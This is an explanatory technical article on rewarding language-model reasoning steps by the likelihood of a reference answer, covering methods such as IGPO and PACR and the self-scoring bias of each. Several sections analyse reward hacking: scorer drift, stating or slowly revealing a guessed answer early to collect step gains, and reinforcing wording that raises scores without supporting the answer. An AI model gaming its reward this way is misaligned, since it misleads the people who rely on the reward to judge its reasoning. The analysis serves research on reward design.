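# Self-Scoring Bias and Gaming in Answer-Likelihood Step Rewards

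## How a step is rewarded by the likelihood of the reference answer

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each position it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws the next token from that distribution. The model can also score existing text by computing the probability of each token given the ones before it. The product of these probabilities is the probability of the passage. Answer-likelihood rewards use this scoring to train a model to produce reasoning that makes a known correct answer more probable.

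### From automatic checkers to reference answers

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy. It produces an output, a procedure assigns that output a number called the reward, and training adjusts the policy's weights to make high-reward outputs more likely. On reasoning tasks, the policy usually writes out its working and then a final answer, and a program gives 1 if the answer is right and 0 if not. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical treatment of the field, calls this reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards and says it is used mainly in mathematics and coding, where a program can often check correctness. It also warns that positive rewards may be rare, in which case many attempts teach the policy nothing.

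Outside those fields, answers are hard to check. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, list chemistry, healthcare, law and economics among the areas that rule-based checking does not cover. Even in arithmetic, a plain string comparison would reject "1.6" when the reference answer is "8/5". A second language model can act as judge, but Zhou and colleagues object that it must be a strong model, takes up memory throughout training and risks reward hacking, in which the model being trained raises its measured reward without achieving what the reward was meant to measure.

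*RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) measured how well each method ranked right responses above wrong ones, using responses to 100 prompts that human annotators had marked as right or wrong. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A rule-based checker scored 0.95 on mathematics and 0.61 on general questions. A language model trained as a verifier scored 0.92 and 0.69.

Many such questions do come with a reference answer, which is supplied with the training data and taken as correct. Both teams therefore skip checking the policy's answer. The policy writes its reasoning, the training code puts the reference answer where the policy's own answer would go, and the reward is how probable the reference answer is at that point. Zhou and colleagues call their method VeriFree, and Yu and colleagues call theirs RLPR. *Language Models Are Hidden Reasoners* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2024) had already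 used the log-probability of the correct answer as a reward, in a method named LaTRO.

In Yu and colleagues' ranking test, the likelihood outperformed the trained verifier on both kinds of question, even when a model of only half a billion parameters computed it. But the responses came from a publicly released model that had not been trained to raise this score. The test therefore supports using the likelihood to judge responses from such a model, but it doesn't show how well the likelihood would work on a policy trained for thousands of updates to raise it.

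### Scoring an answer in one pass

The scorer is the model whose probabilities are used to compute the reward. The training code joins the question, the reasoning so far and the reference answer into one sequence, runs the scorer over it once, and reads off the probabilities it assigns to the answer's tokens. Scoring requires no sampling because the sequence already contains the answer. *NOVER* (2025) scores answers this way, and the computation takes about 5% of its total training time.

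Tokenisers split text differently depending on what surrounds it, so swapping in a different answer can change the tokens just before it. Zhou and colleagues avoid this by ending the reasoning one character before the end of the opening answer tag, where standard tokenisers always split the text in the same place.

Write $q$ for the question, $z$ for the reasoning so far and $a = (a_1, \dots, a_L)$ for the tokens of the reference answer. The answer likelihood is the probability the scorer gives the whole answer:

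$$p(a \mid q, z) = \prod_{j=1}^{L} p(a_j \mid q, z, a_1, \dots, a_{j-1})$$

Methods differ in how they turn the $L$ token probabilities into a single number. Yu and colleagues give two three-token sequences that differ only in the first token, and they show how much the choice matters:

| Way of combining | Tokens at 0.01, 0.7, 0.9 | Tokens at 0.05, 0.7, 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability (the product) | 0.0063 | 0.0315 |
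| Log-probability (sum of natural logs) | −5.07 | −3.46 |
| Log-probability per token | −1.69 | −1.15 |
| Mean token probability | 0.537 | 0.550 |

VeriFree uses the product of the token probabilities, which in this example grows fivefold because one unlikely token became slightly more likely. Yu and colleagues consider the product too sensitive, since a harmless synonym can change it sharply, so RLPR uses the mean token probability instead. When they used sequence likelihood as the reward in RLPR, accuracy on TheoremQA, a set of university-level science problems, fell from 55.4% to 33.5%.

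The other difficulty is that long answers have tiny total probabilities. An answer of 200 tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a total probability of about 0.0000000007, which is useless as a reward, while its log-probability is a manageable −21. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt et al., 2026) compared the variants on two mathematics datasets with short answers and two datasets with long free-form answers. Only the rewards that use log-probabilities worked in every setting.

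### The step gain

So far a whole piece of reasoning gets one score. To reward its parts, the training code scores the reference answer at every boundary between steps and takes differences. A step can be a stretch of reasoning or, for an agent that uses tools, one turn of thinking, calling a tool and receiving the result. The step gain is the change in the log of the answer likelihood when one step $s_t$ joins the steps before it:

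$$g_t = \log p(a \mid q, s_1, \dots, s_t) - \log p(a \mid q, s_1, \dots, s_{t-1})$$

Take an invented case with a two-token reference answer and three steps, the second of which leads the agent astray.

| Scored after | Token probabilities | Answer likelihood | Log | Step gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 0.10, 0.40 | 0.040 | −3.22 | |
| Step 1 | 0.30, 0.80 | 0.240 | −1.43 | +1.79 |
| Step 2 | 0.20, 0.60 | 0.120 | −2.12 | −0.69 |
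| Step 3 | 0.90, 0.95 | 0.855 | −0.16 | +1.96 |

The gains add up to 3.06, which is the log of 0.855 minus the log of 0.040. The intermediate scores cancel, so dividing the reasoning into steps changes only how much credit each step gets, not the total.

There is a tempting way to read the gain as evidence. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) applies the same formula to an agent that asks users clarifying questions, with the user's true goal in the place of the reference answer. By Bayes' theorem the gain equals

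$$\log \frac{P(\text{reply} \mid \text{goal}, \text{question asked})}{P(\text{reply} \mid \text{question asked})}$$

With the earlier context held fixed, the reward is large when the reply fits the true goal and would be surprising otherwise. This Bayesian interpretation suits a reply from a user or a page from a search engine, because that text comes from outside the policy. It suits a step of pure reasoning less well, because the policy writes that step itself and can write whatever raises the reward. A scorer's probabilities also need not obey Bayes' theorem exactly.

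### Information Gain-based Policy Optimization

*Information Gain-based Policy Optimization* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2026), presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference, gives the fullest worked example of a step-gain reward, a method called IGPO. A related method, PACR, rewards the steps of a written solution in a similar way. IGPO trains search agents. In each turn before the last, the agent thinks, sends a query to a web search tool and receives results. In the last turn, it answers. A run can last ten turns.

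The reward for every turn except the last is its step gain, computed from the log-probability per token. The last turn earns an outcome reward, the word-level F1 score, which measures how much the words in the agent's answer overlap with those in the reference answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. An output in the wrong format earns a fixed penalty instead.

Halfway through a search, the agent would normally keep searching, so a reference answer placed straight after a page of results would have a low probability just because of the format. IGPO therefore inserts a short thought before the answer, "Now there's enough information to answer", then closes the thinking section and puts the answer inside the usual answer tags. The phrase is the same after every turn, so much of its effect should cancel in the difference between turns. But the phrase is often untrue, since the agent may have nowhere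 near enough information after the first turn. The score is then the probability of the answer in a situation the agent would seldom reach on its own.

Scoring after every turn normally takes one pass per turn. Wang and colleagues append one copy of the answer for each scoring point to the end of the run and restrict what each copy can attend to, so that a single pass gives all the scores. A training step takes less than 0.02% longer than with GRPO, the standard method described below.

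The turn reward depends on the policy's own weights, so training could differentiate through it and push the weights directly towards the reference answer. IGPO prevents this with a stop-gradient, which treats each computed reward as a fixed number during an update. The scorer still changes between updates, because the next batch is scored with the new weights. VeriFree and LaTRO do include a gradient term that trains the policy on the reference answer itself.

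IGPO builds on Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common training method that samples several responses to the same question, then normalises each reward by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. If one of four responses is right, the rewards 1, 0, 0, 0 become roughly +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, and training makes the first response more likely and the rest less likely. If all four are wrong, every normalised reward is zero and the question contributes nothing to training. Wang and colleagues found this in a substantial share of groups under plain GRPO, especially with a small model. Step gains help because they usually differ between responses even when every final answer is wrong.

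IGPO samples 16 runs per question. It normalises the gains from all turns in all 16 runs together, using their mean and standard deviation, and normalises the 16 outcome rewards separately. F1 stays between 0 and 1 while log gains have no such limits, so a shared scale would let one kind of reward dominate the other. Each turn then receives the sum of its own normalised reward and all later ones in the run. Training applies that sum to the tokens the policy wrote in the turn, but not to the tokens the search tool returned. A turn with a positive gain can still get a negative normalised reward if its gain is below the average across the 16 runs.

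In one example from the paper, the question asks for the birthday of the mother of Augusta Marie of Holstein-Gottorp. The agent looks up Augusta Marie, then her parents, then her mother, and the gains are −0.39, +0.45 and +0.78. The first search looks like a sensible move that happened to return the wrong person's birthday, though Wang and colleagues treat it as a failure that deserved its penalty. Summing over later turns gives it back some of the credit. In another example, the question is "Who is the author of Childhood?" and the reference answer is Leo Tolstoy. The agent found a different book with that title, by Nathalie Sarraute, and lost 0.81 even though the finding was correct. IGPO did worse than GRPO on about 3.6% of test questions, and Wang and colleagues attribute most of these cases to ambiguous questions like this one.

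### How well IGPO works

Wang and colleagues trained two sizes of the Qwen2.5-Instruct model and tested them on seven question-answering datasets. These are the average F1 scores, in per cent:

| Reward in training | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome only (plain GRPO) | 32.3 | 51.9 |
| Step gains only | 34.6 | 53.5 |
| Both | 48.9 | 60.2 |

The finer design choices matter less. The larger model averages 58.7 with gains measured in plain probability and joint normalisation. Separate normalisation raises the average to 59.4, and also switching to log-probabilities raises it to 60.2, the full method's score.

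Wang and colleagues conclude from the middle row that the reward "is not subject to reward hacking", since training on a bad reward with no outcome signal would usually collapse. That conclusion is too strong. The row shows that step gains alone can train an agent that answers about as well as one trained with plain GRPO, but it doesn't show where those gains came from. A policy can collect some reward illegitimately while its answers still improve.

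As a more direct check, they took questions that both the IGPO agent and the GRPO agent had answered correctly, removed the final answers, and asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to work out the answer from the remaining reasoning. It succeeded on 92.0% of the larger IGPO model's traces and 89.0% of GRPO's. The difference is modest, and a trace that names the answer partway through would easily pass.

Other groups have not reproduced the large lead. Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols*, rebuilt IGPO and three other methods in one codebase, with a local copy of Wikipedia as the search engine and at most four tool calls per run by default. IGPO beat outcome-only training in one of five combinations of model and tool-call format, by half a point of exact-match accuracy. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the larger of the models Wang and colleagues had used, IGPO scored 33.8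 to outcome-only training's 45.2 in one format and 38.1 to 39.6 in the other. On the untuned base model, it scored 29.7 to 45.5. Zhao and colleagues suspect that a base model follows instructions too poorly for its answer probabilities to mean much, which would make the reward mostly noise.

They also found that, with the newer Qwen3-8B model, IGPO's agent averaged about three searches per question, while the outcome-only agent averaged 1.7. In a separate analysis of individual searches, 40% of what IGPO's agent retrieved overlapped with earlier results, compared with 4% for the outcome-only agent. However, IGPO scored higher than the outcome-only agent, at 47.9 against 46.1, when the training set held only questions that the search engine could support.

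Chen, Zong and colleagues (*A²TGPO*, 2026) likewise found IGPO within about a point of GRPO in most of their comparisons. They describe IGPO with plain probabilities and joint normalisation, which is not the final design, but that version lost only 1.5 points in Wang and colleagues' own ablation, so the difference in design can't explain much of the gap. They mainly criticise IGPO for pooling turns. A first search tends to bring a large gain simply because it comes first, and pooling rewards it for its position. When they compared each turn only with the same-numbered turn of other runs, the average on multi-step questions with a 4-billion-parameter model rose from 44.9 to 46.3, just above GRPO's 46.0.

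The gain does seem to carry real information about whether a run will succeed. In *Information Gain-based Rollout Policy Optimization*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) use a close variant to decide which partial searches to give more computation. They observed during IGPO training that runs ending in a correct answer had accumulated much larger gains than failed ones. But some of that correlation is built in, because the same model scores the reference answer and then produces its own, so a high score almost guarantees a better chance of success. On present evidence, IGPO's eight-point lead on the 7-billion-parameter model looks like the result of one particular setup.

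### Four choices of scorer

None of the formulas above settles whose probabilities go into them. There are four main options:

- A current-policy scorer is the policy itself, with its latest weights.
- A frozen scorer is a copy of the policy that the developers save at one point and never update. *CIGPO* (2026) computes the same turn-by-turn gain with such a copy.
- A lagged scorer is a copy that follows the policy with a delay, through periodic copying or through averaging of weights; the proxy model in *NOVER* is an example.
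- A separate scorer is a different model, often a larger one, that is not a copy of the policy.

VeriFree, RLPR, LaTRO and IGPO all use the current policy. So does the more recent *GeneralThinker* (2026), which feeds each response back into the policy with the correct answer swapped in.

LaTRO, IGPO, VeriFree and RLPR all score the reference answer with the current policy, so an update that changes how the policy reasons also changes the scorer for its next attempt. LaTRO and IGPO keep a reference copy of the model, but they use it only to penalize the policy for moving too far from that copy, not to score answers. VeriFree keeps no such copy. Kwiatkowski and colleagues describe this family of methods as scoring under "the initial policy model", but the reward formulas in the VeriFree and RLPR papers contain the current weights.

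## Why the reward can rise when the reasoning has not improved

When the policy scores its own reasoning, training can raise the reward by changing what the policy writes or by changing how it scores what it has written. The gradient of the expected reward has a separate term for each.

### The two terms of the gradient

Write $\pi_\theta$ for the policy with weights $\theta$, and take the log of the answer likelihood as the reward. Training tries to raise the average reward over all the reasoning the policy might write for a question:

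$$J(\theta) = \sum_z \pi_\theta(z \mid q)\,\log \pi_\theta(a \mid q, z)$$

The weights appear in both factors, so the product rule gives two sums. Since $\nabla \pi_\theta = \pi_\theta \nabla \log \pi_\theta$, both sums are averages over reasoning sampled from the policy:

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \pi_\theta}\Big[\underbrace{\log \pi_\theta(a \mid q, z)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(z \mid q)}_{\text{reasoning term}} + \underbrace{\nabla \log \pi_\theta(a \mid q, z)}_{\text{answer term}}\Big]$$

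*Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) builds a training method called JEPO on this gradient. The reasoning term is ordinary reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring reasoning more likely relative to the rest. The answer term is supervised learning, which trains the policy to write the reference answer after whatever reasoning it produced.

Suppose a policy's answer does not depend on its reasoning, so that the reference answer has probability 0.1 whatever reasoning comes before it. The reasoning term then averages to zero, because all reasoning earns the same reward. The answer term still raises the probability of the reference answer, so the reward can climb from −2.3 almost to 0 while the reasoning contributes nothing. *BOW* (2025), a paper on training models to reason about the next word of a text, proves the general result that once the answer stops depending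 on the reasoning, the reasoning term vanishes while the answer term can continue to improve the score.

Methods give the answer term different weights. In LaTRO and the basic form of JEPO, the weight is always 1. Zhou and colleagues object to this with an example in which the policy's reasoning ends with "a total of 7 apples", but the reference answer is 6. A fixed weight of 1 trains the policy to write "6" straight after an argument for 7. VeriFree multiplies the answer term by the answer likelihood, so if "6" has a probability of 0.01 after this reasoning, the term's effect is a hundredth as strong.

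In practice, Tang and colleagues also give the answer term less weight when answers are short. Weights between 0 and 0.01 tended to work for short mathematical answers, while long-form answers such as proofs needed a weight of about 1. The apples objection therefore matters most for long answers. Kwiatkowski and colleagues found that their policies stopped writing nearly all reasoning on long proofs. They considered whether the answer term might outweigh the reasoning term, but found no complete explanation.

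### Drift under a stop-gradient

A stop-gradient, as in IGPO, deletes the answer term, so training adjusts only the probabilities of tokens the policy wrote.

Differentiating through a step gain would train the policy to give the reference answer after the step and to avoid giving it before the step. The reward could then rise because the policy had become worse at answering early. Treating the gain as a constant during differentiation removes this perverse incentive.

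The scorer still changes during training when the reward is treated as a constant. *RLP* (Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues, 2025) is a clear example. Its model writes a short thought before predicting the next token of an ordinary document, and the reward measures how much the thought raises the probability of the true token. The method treats this reward as a constant and trains only on the tokens of the thought. But the same network writes the thoughts and scores the true token, so each update also changes the scorer.

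A first-order approximation shows the size of the effect. Let $A_i$ be the normalised reward of response $z_i$ and $\eta$ the learning rate. A simple update moves the weights by $\eta \sum_i A_i \nabla \log \pi_\theta(z_i \mid q)$. The score of any fixed piece of reasoning $z$ then changes by about

$$\eta \sum_i A_i \;\nabla \log \pi_\theta(a \mid q, z) \cdot \nabla \log \pi_\theta(z_i \mid q)$$

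This change in the score of unchanged text is scorer drift. It is zero only if the dot products are zero or cancel out. They are likely to be large when the reasoning and the answer share words. For example, if the reference answer is "Paris" and the high-scoring responses mention Paris along the way, training makes the word more likely in reasoning about that question. The same weights predict the word in the answer slot, so "Paris" probably becomes more likely there too, even after a poor argument.

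IGPO's outcome reward can also raise the step reward without improving the reasoning, in a more ordinary way. Whenever the agent answers correctly, the update can make the correct answer itself more likely.

### Separating new text from a changed scorer

A developer who has kept the old weights and the old responses can measure how much of a rise in reward comes from each source. It takes two extra scoring runs, in which the old scorer reads the new reasoning and the new scorer reads the old reasoning. Here is a hypothetical result, with mean log answer likelihoods:

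| | Old scorer | New scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Old reasoning | −2.0 | −1.5 |
| New reasoning | −1.8 | −1.2 |

The reward in the training log would rise from −2.0 to −1.2, a gain of 0.8. The old scorer gives the new reasoning −1.8, so 0.2 of the gain comes from the text. The other 0.6 comes from drift in the scorer, because the new scorer gives the same reasoning −1.2.

The split depends on the order of comparison. If we change the scorer first, drift accounts for 0.5 (from −2.0 to −1.5) and the text for 0.3 (from −1.5 to −1.2). Both orders are valid, but their results differ by 0.1. This is because the update favoured the way the policy now writes, raising the score of the new reasoning by 0.6 and the score of the old reasoning by only 0.5.

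Splitting the rise in reward into a text part and a drift part narrows down where to look, but it doesn't show whether the reasoning has improved. New text can score better just because it states the answer early. Drift can reflect a real improvement if the policy has learned to draw the right conclusion from sound working that it used to misread.

### Which drift affects training

Much of the drift raises the reported reward without affecting what the policy learns. Kwiatkowski and colleagues prove that subtracting any quantity that doesn't depend on the reasoning leaves the expected gradient unchanged. Group normalisation does this subtraction automatically. If four responses score −2.0, −1.6, −1.4 and −1.0, and drift adds 0.6 to each, the mean also rises by 0.6, so the normalised rewards do not change.

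*RLP* subtracts a baseline from its reward, the log-probability that a slowly updated copy of the model gives the true token without any thought. Hatamizadeh and colleagues describe the copy's lag as a way to mitigate reward hacking. But every thought sampled at the same point in the document has the same baseline, and their algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward, so the baseline cancels. It changes the reported reward but not the weight updates.

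The reward's average accuracy is a poor guide to its quality as a training signal. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) describes a judge model whose average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy for all 100 training steps. A constant offset like this would do no harm under GRPO. The paper's more useful measurement is how often the reward ranks a correct answer above a wrong one within a group.

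The cancellation is less complete with plain probabilities, because adding a constant to every log score multiplies every probability by the same factor. VeriFree subtracts the mean reward of the other responses in the group but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so doubling every answer likelihood doubles the reasoning term, though it doesn't change how the responses rank. VeriFree also applies the subtraction only to the reasoning term, so the answer term keeps its full weight and gets stronger when likelihoods rise across the whole group.

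Step gains cancel some drift before any normalisation. If an update adds the same amount to the scores before and after a step, their difference doesn't change. *IG-Search* (2026) uses a similar subtraction for search agents, with the same weights producing both scores. It compares the answer's log-probability after the retrieved documents with its average log-probability after random ones. *CIGPO* lists "non-stationary reward drift" among its reasons for using a frozen scorer, but its reward is also a difference between scores for two prefixes. Even with a current-policy scorer, only drift that affects the two prefixes differently would change that reward.

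Memorising answers raises a reward that uses the full score but tends to lower one that uses step gains, because no probability can exceed 1 and a higher starting likelihood leaves less room for reasoning to raise it. Suppose the policy memorises an answer, and the answer's likelihood given the question alone rises from 0.04 to 0.5. The largest total gain in log-likelihood that any reasoning could earn then falls from 3.22 to 0.69.

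IGPO does not always cancel out that lower gain either. For example, one run might search once and another three times on the same question. If the score for the question alone rises by 0.4 and all the other scores stay the same, both runs' first gains fall by 0.4. IGPO pools the four gains, so their mean falls by 0.2. After IGPO subtracts the mean, each first search is worth 0.2 less than before and each later search 0.2 more. The short run's total therefore falls by 0.2 and the long run's rises by 0.2. Leaving aside the division by the standard deviation, training now favours the longer run a little more, although no search has become more useful.

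Drift that favours particular wording is the most direct problem, because it changes the ranking of responses. Suppose four responses to a question all score −2.00, and two of them contain the phrase "the only remaining possibility is". An update elsewhere in training makes the scorer slightly more responsive to that phrase, and those two now score −1.99. Group normalisation divides by the standard deviation, so this difference of 0.01 becomes a reward of +1 for the two responses with the phrase and −1 for the other two. Training then makes the phrase more common, and if those updates also strengthen the link between the phrase and the answer, the phrase raises scores further and is reinforced again.

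*Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025) documents a more severe version of this problem in training without reference answers, where the reward comes from the policy's own confidence or agreement with itself. On arithmetic problems, errors in the reward accumulated, and the policy was increasingly rewarded for wrong answers. A reference answer prevents the worst of this, since a policy can't raise the likelihood of the right answer by becoming more confident in a wrong one. But training can still reinforce wording that makes the right answer likely without supporting it.

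### The case for self-scoring

Self-scoring has a good argument in its favour, and Zhou and colleagues give it in its cleanest form. Suppose that exactly one string counts as correct. The policy writes reasoning $z$, then samples an answer $y$, and a checker gives 1 if $y$ matches the reference answer $a$ and 0 otherwise. The expected reward for that reasoning is

$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid q, z)\,\mathbb{1}[y = a] = \pi_\theta(a \mid q, z)$$

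A checker gives a reward of 1 for the right answer and 0 for any other. For a given piece of reasoning, the policy's expected success rate is therefore the probability it assigns to the right answer, which VeriFree uses as its reward. Averaged over the reasoning the policy might write, VeriFree's reward has the same expected value and gradient as the checker's.

The likelihood is also less noisy. If the policy would answer correctly 30% of the time after a given chain of reasoning, the checker returns 1 or 0 depending on which answer is sampled, while the likelihood is 0.3 every time. Zhou and colleagues prove that the gradient estimate based on the likelihood never has a higher variance than the one based on the checker.

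If an update makes the reference answer more probable after the same text, the policy will answer correctly more often after that text, so its reward should rise. A frozen scorer would miss this improvement because it would measure the success rate of an earlier version of the policy. The current policy's likelihood of the reference answer is an unbiased estimate of its own accuracy.

The experiments support the argument as far as accuracy goes. On MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, VeriFree scored 46.9%, 63.5% and 67.2% with models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, while training with a separate verifier model gave 47.0%, 63.0% and 65.9%. Assuming a single correct string also seemed to do little harm, since results improved only slightly when Zhou and colleagues supplied several equivalent forms of each answer in a mathematics dataset.

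However, the identity holds only for plain probability. If a policy gives the reference answers to two questions probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02, its expected success rate is 50% and its mean log score is −1.97. If training moves both probabilities to 0.5, the success rate is still 50%, but the mean log score rises to −0.69. A log reward can therefore rise with no change in accuracy. The identity also assumes that the policy samples its answers from the same unmodified distribution that supplies the score. Always choosing the most likely token, as Zhou and colleagues do in most of their tests, can give a different success rate.

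The more important limit is that success here means only giving the correct answer. Yu and colleagues write that the probability of a correct answer "directly indicates its internal evaluation of the reasoning quality", but the identity doesn't support that. A policy that has memorised an answer can write irrelevant reasoning and then give the right answer with a probability of 0.95. That score estimates the policy's success rate exactly but doesn't measure whether the reasoning was sound, so the bias comes from inferring good reasoning from a likely answer.

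Zhou and colleagues make a milder version of the same inference. During training of the 8-billion-parameter model, mean answer likelihood correlated with MMLU-Pro accuracy at 0.82, and they conclude that this confidence is a good proxy for reasoning ability. But any two quantities that rise together during training will correlate, and multiple-choice accuracy again measures answers rather than reasoning.

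An automatic checker also rewards a correct answer that follows irrelevant reasoning, and under the single-answer assumption its gradient contains the same reasoning and answer terms as VeriFree's. A developer who accepts checker rewards in mathematics therefore has little reason to reject VeriFree's reward on this ground alone. This defense of self-scoring is much weaker for log rewards, for answer terms with a fixed weight, and for scores taken before the policy has finished reasoning.

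### Forcing an answer partway through

VeriFree takes its score at a point where the policy has finished its reasoning and opened the answer tag. A step reward needs scores at earlier points, where the policy would normally go on thinking or searching. If $h$ is the unfinished reasoning, there are two different quantities:

$$V(h) = \mathbb{E}_{r \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid q, h)}\big[\pi_\theta(a \mid q, h, r)\big], \qquad F(h) = \pi_\theta(a \mid q, h, s)$$

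$V(h)$ is the expected success rate if the policy continues from $h$ with its own remaining reasoning $r$. $F(h)$ is the likelihood of the answer when inserted text $s$ makes the policy answer immediately. VeriFree's identity shows that the answer's likelihood equals the success rate once the reasoning is complete, but it gives no reason to expect $F(h)$ to equal $V(h)$ before then.

Wang and Zhu (2026), in *The Detection-Extraction Gap*, compared a model's answers when it keeps reasoning with its answers when forced to stop. They cut solutions to 500 mathematics problems at various points, let the model continue freely eight times from each cut, and separately forced an immediate answer. After the first 10% of the reasoning by Qwen3-32B in thinking mode, at least three quarters of the free continuations were right on 70% of the problems, while the forced answer was right on 34%. By 70% of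 the way through, the gap was below five percentage points.

In one error, for the sum 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … + 99 − 100, all eight continuations reached −50, but the forced answer was 50. In another, on a problem with nested powers of 2, all eight reached 256, but the forced answer was 4, the value of an intermediate step. Wang and Zhu explain the gap as a shift in distribution. The total variation distance between the distributions with and without the forcing phrase is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event, so it limits how much the phrase can change the probability of a right answer. Their test checks a generated answer rather than the likelihood of the reference answer, but both depend on the same artificial context.

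The gap shrinks as the reasoning proceeds, so a step gain doesn't cancel it as it would a constant gap, and later steps can be credited with progress that earlier steps had already secured. Suppose the policy's chance of success, $V$, is 0.8 both before and after a step, while $F$ rises from 0.20 to 0.75. The step earns a gain of 1.32 even though $V$ didn't change.

*Thought Anchors* (2025) forced an answer 100 times after each sentence of a model's reasoning and measured how much the distribution of answers changed. Sentences that carried out calculations changed it most. The paper warns that earlier sentences may already have determined those calculations, in which case a forced-answer score credits the arithmetic but not the decision to do it.

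How much this harms training depends on how a method passes rewards between steps. In IGPO, the gains credited to a turn add up, before normalisation, to the score after the last search minus the score before the turn. The score before the turn can't depend on what the agent does in the turn, so on average it doesn't influence which action training favours. The score after the last search does, but forcing an answer should distort that score least because the agent is about to answer anyway. Pooled normalisation makes this inexact, but IGPO is probably less exposed than one would expect from the untrue phrase it inserts. *CIGPO* doesn't use discounted returns across turns, so a distorted score partway through directly affects a turn's reward.

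*TreeHCA* (2026) scores an agent's turns with the policy after a fixed instruction to answer, and describes the result as a "computable surrogate" for the probability of success. The evidence doesn't support a much stronger claim. *PRInTS* (2025) estimates the success rate itself by letting the agent continue several times from each step and comparing the mean accuracy before and after the step. But eight continuations at each of ten steps would mean 80 extra partial runs for a single response, and a success rate of 50% estimated from eight continuations would still have a standard error of about 18 percentage points, enough to hide the effect of most individual steps.

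## Stating or guessing the answer early

A policy can also collect step gains while the scorer stays the same. Language models readily copy from their context, so once a response contains "The answer is 204", the scorer will usually give "204" a high probability at the next scoring point, even if nothing in the response supports it.

### Two traces with the same total

Here are two invented responses to the same question. The gradual trace reaches the answer over three steps, while the early trace states it in step 1 and explains it afterwards.

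| | Question only | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual trace: answer likelihood | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Gradual trace: step gain | | +0.69 | +1.10 | +1.10 |
| Early trace: answer likelihood | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Early trace: step gain | | +2.89 | 0 | 0 |

Write $L_t$ for the log answer likelihood after step $t$. As in the earlier worked example, the scores in between cancel, so the gains telescope:

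$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} g_t = \sum_{t=1}^{T} (L_t - L_{t-1}) = L_T - L_0$$

The step rewards in each trace therefore sum to log 0.90 − log 0.05, or 2.89 nats (the unit of natural logarithms). A plain sum neither rewards nor penalizes stating the answer early.

Discounting breaks the tie. A discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 multiplies the gain at step $t$ by $\gamma^{t-1}$, so later gains count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the gradual trace earns 0.69 + 0.9 × 1.10 + 0.81 × 1.10, or about 2.57, while the early trace still earns 2.89. Rearranging the discounted sum shows why:

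$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{t-1} g_t = \gamma^{T-1} L_T - L_0 + (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \gamma^{t-1} L_t$$

The intermediate scores no longer cancel, and each has a positive weight, so making the answer likely sooner always raises the sum. The effect grows with the length of the solution. A twenty-step solution that gains all its 2.89 nats in the last step would add only 0.39 nats to the sum. Potential-based shaping, an older technique for adding intermediate rewards, avoids this by discounting the later score in each difference.

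If the reward is instead the share of steps that raise the answer likelihood, the gradual trace scores 3 out of 3 and the early trace 1 out of 3, so the ranking reverses. But the size of each rise no longer matters, so a trace that goes from 0.050 to 0.051, 0.052 and 0.053 also scores 3 out of 3, for a total gain of 0.06 nats. A policy that has already guessed 204 would do best to reveal it slowly, writing first that the answer is even, then that it is above 200, then that it is below 210. Flat stretches are also unlikely to be perfectly flat in practice. If random fluctuations give each of the early trace's last two steps an even chance of raising the likelihood, its expected score is 2 out of 3.

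Even without discounting, a trace that states the answer early can get more reward for its first step than a gradual trace with the same total gain. *CIGPO* places each turn's gain on that turn alone. If a method like this pooled the six gains in the table and normalised them, the answer-stating step would get +1.98 and the gradual trace's steps would get −0.28, +0.14 and +0.14. IGPO also adds the normalised gains of all later turns, which brings the first step of both traces to zero, but only because the early trace continues for two idle steps. If it stops after step 1, the mean of the four remaining gains is 1.45, and normalisation subtracts that mean once from the early trace and three times from the gradual one. The early trace's first step then gets +1.70 and the gradual trace's gets −1.70.

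### How PACR uses the gain

Yoon, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *PACR*, apply step gains to written solutions of mathematics problems. They split each solution at line breaks and full stops, and after each piece they insert a phrase such as "So the final answer is" followed by the reference answer. The current policy does the scoring. PACR comes in two versions:

- Sparse-PACR gives the whole solution one reward, the share of its steps with a positive gain.
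- Dense-PACR gives each step the discounted sum of its own gain and all later ones. It then compares that sum with the same-numbered step in the other responses to the question, and rescales so that the lowest gets 0 and the highest gets 1.

Both versions weight the process reward at 0.1 and the reward for a correct final answer at 0.9. Yoon and colleagues do not give the value of the discount factor.

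With a discount of 0.9, Dense-PACR would start from sums of 2.57, 2.09 and 1.10 for the gradual trace above and 2.89, 0 and 0 for the early one. After rescaling, the early trace's first step, which states the answer, gets 1, while the gradual trace's first step, which begins a real derivation, gets 0. In steps 2 and 3, the gradual trace gets 1 and the early trace gets 0.

Yoon and colleagues justify the reward with a short proof. Let $H$ be the steps so far, $h$ the next step and $a$ the reference answer. It starts from the Bayesian form of the step gain, here with a step of reasoning in place of a user's reply:

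$$g(h) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(h \mid q, a, H)}{\pi_\theta(h \mid q, H)}$$

The numerator is the probability that the policy writes this step when given the answer, and the denominator is the probability that it writes the step without being given the answer. If $h$ is sampled from the numerator's distribution, which Yoon and colleagues call the oracle policy, the average gain is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two distributions, a measure of their difference that is never negative. On average, therefore, a step sampled from the oracle policy raises the answer's likelihood or leaves it unchanged.

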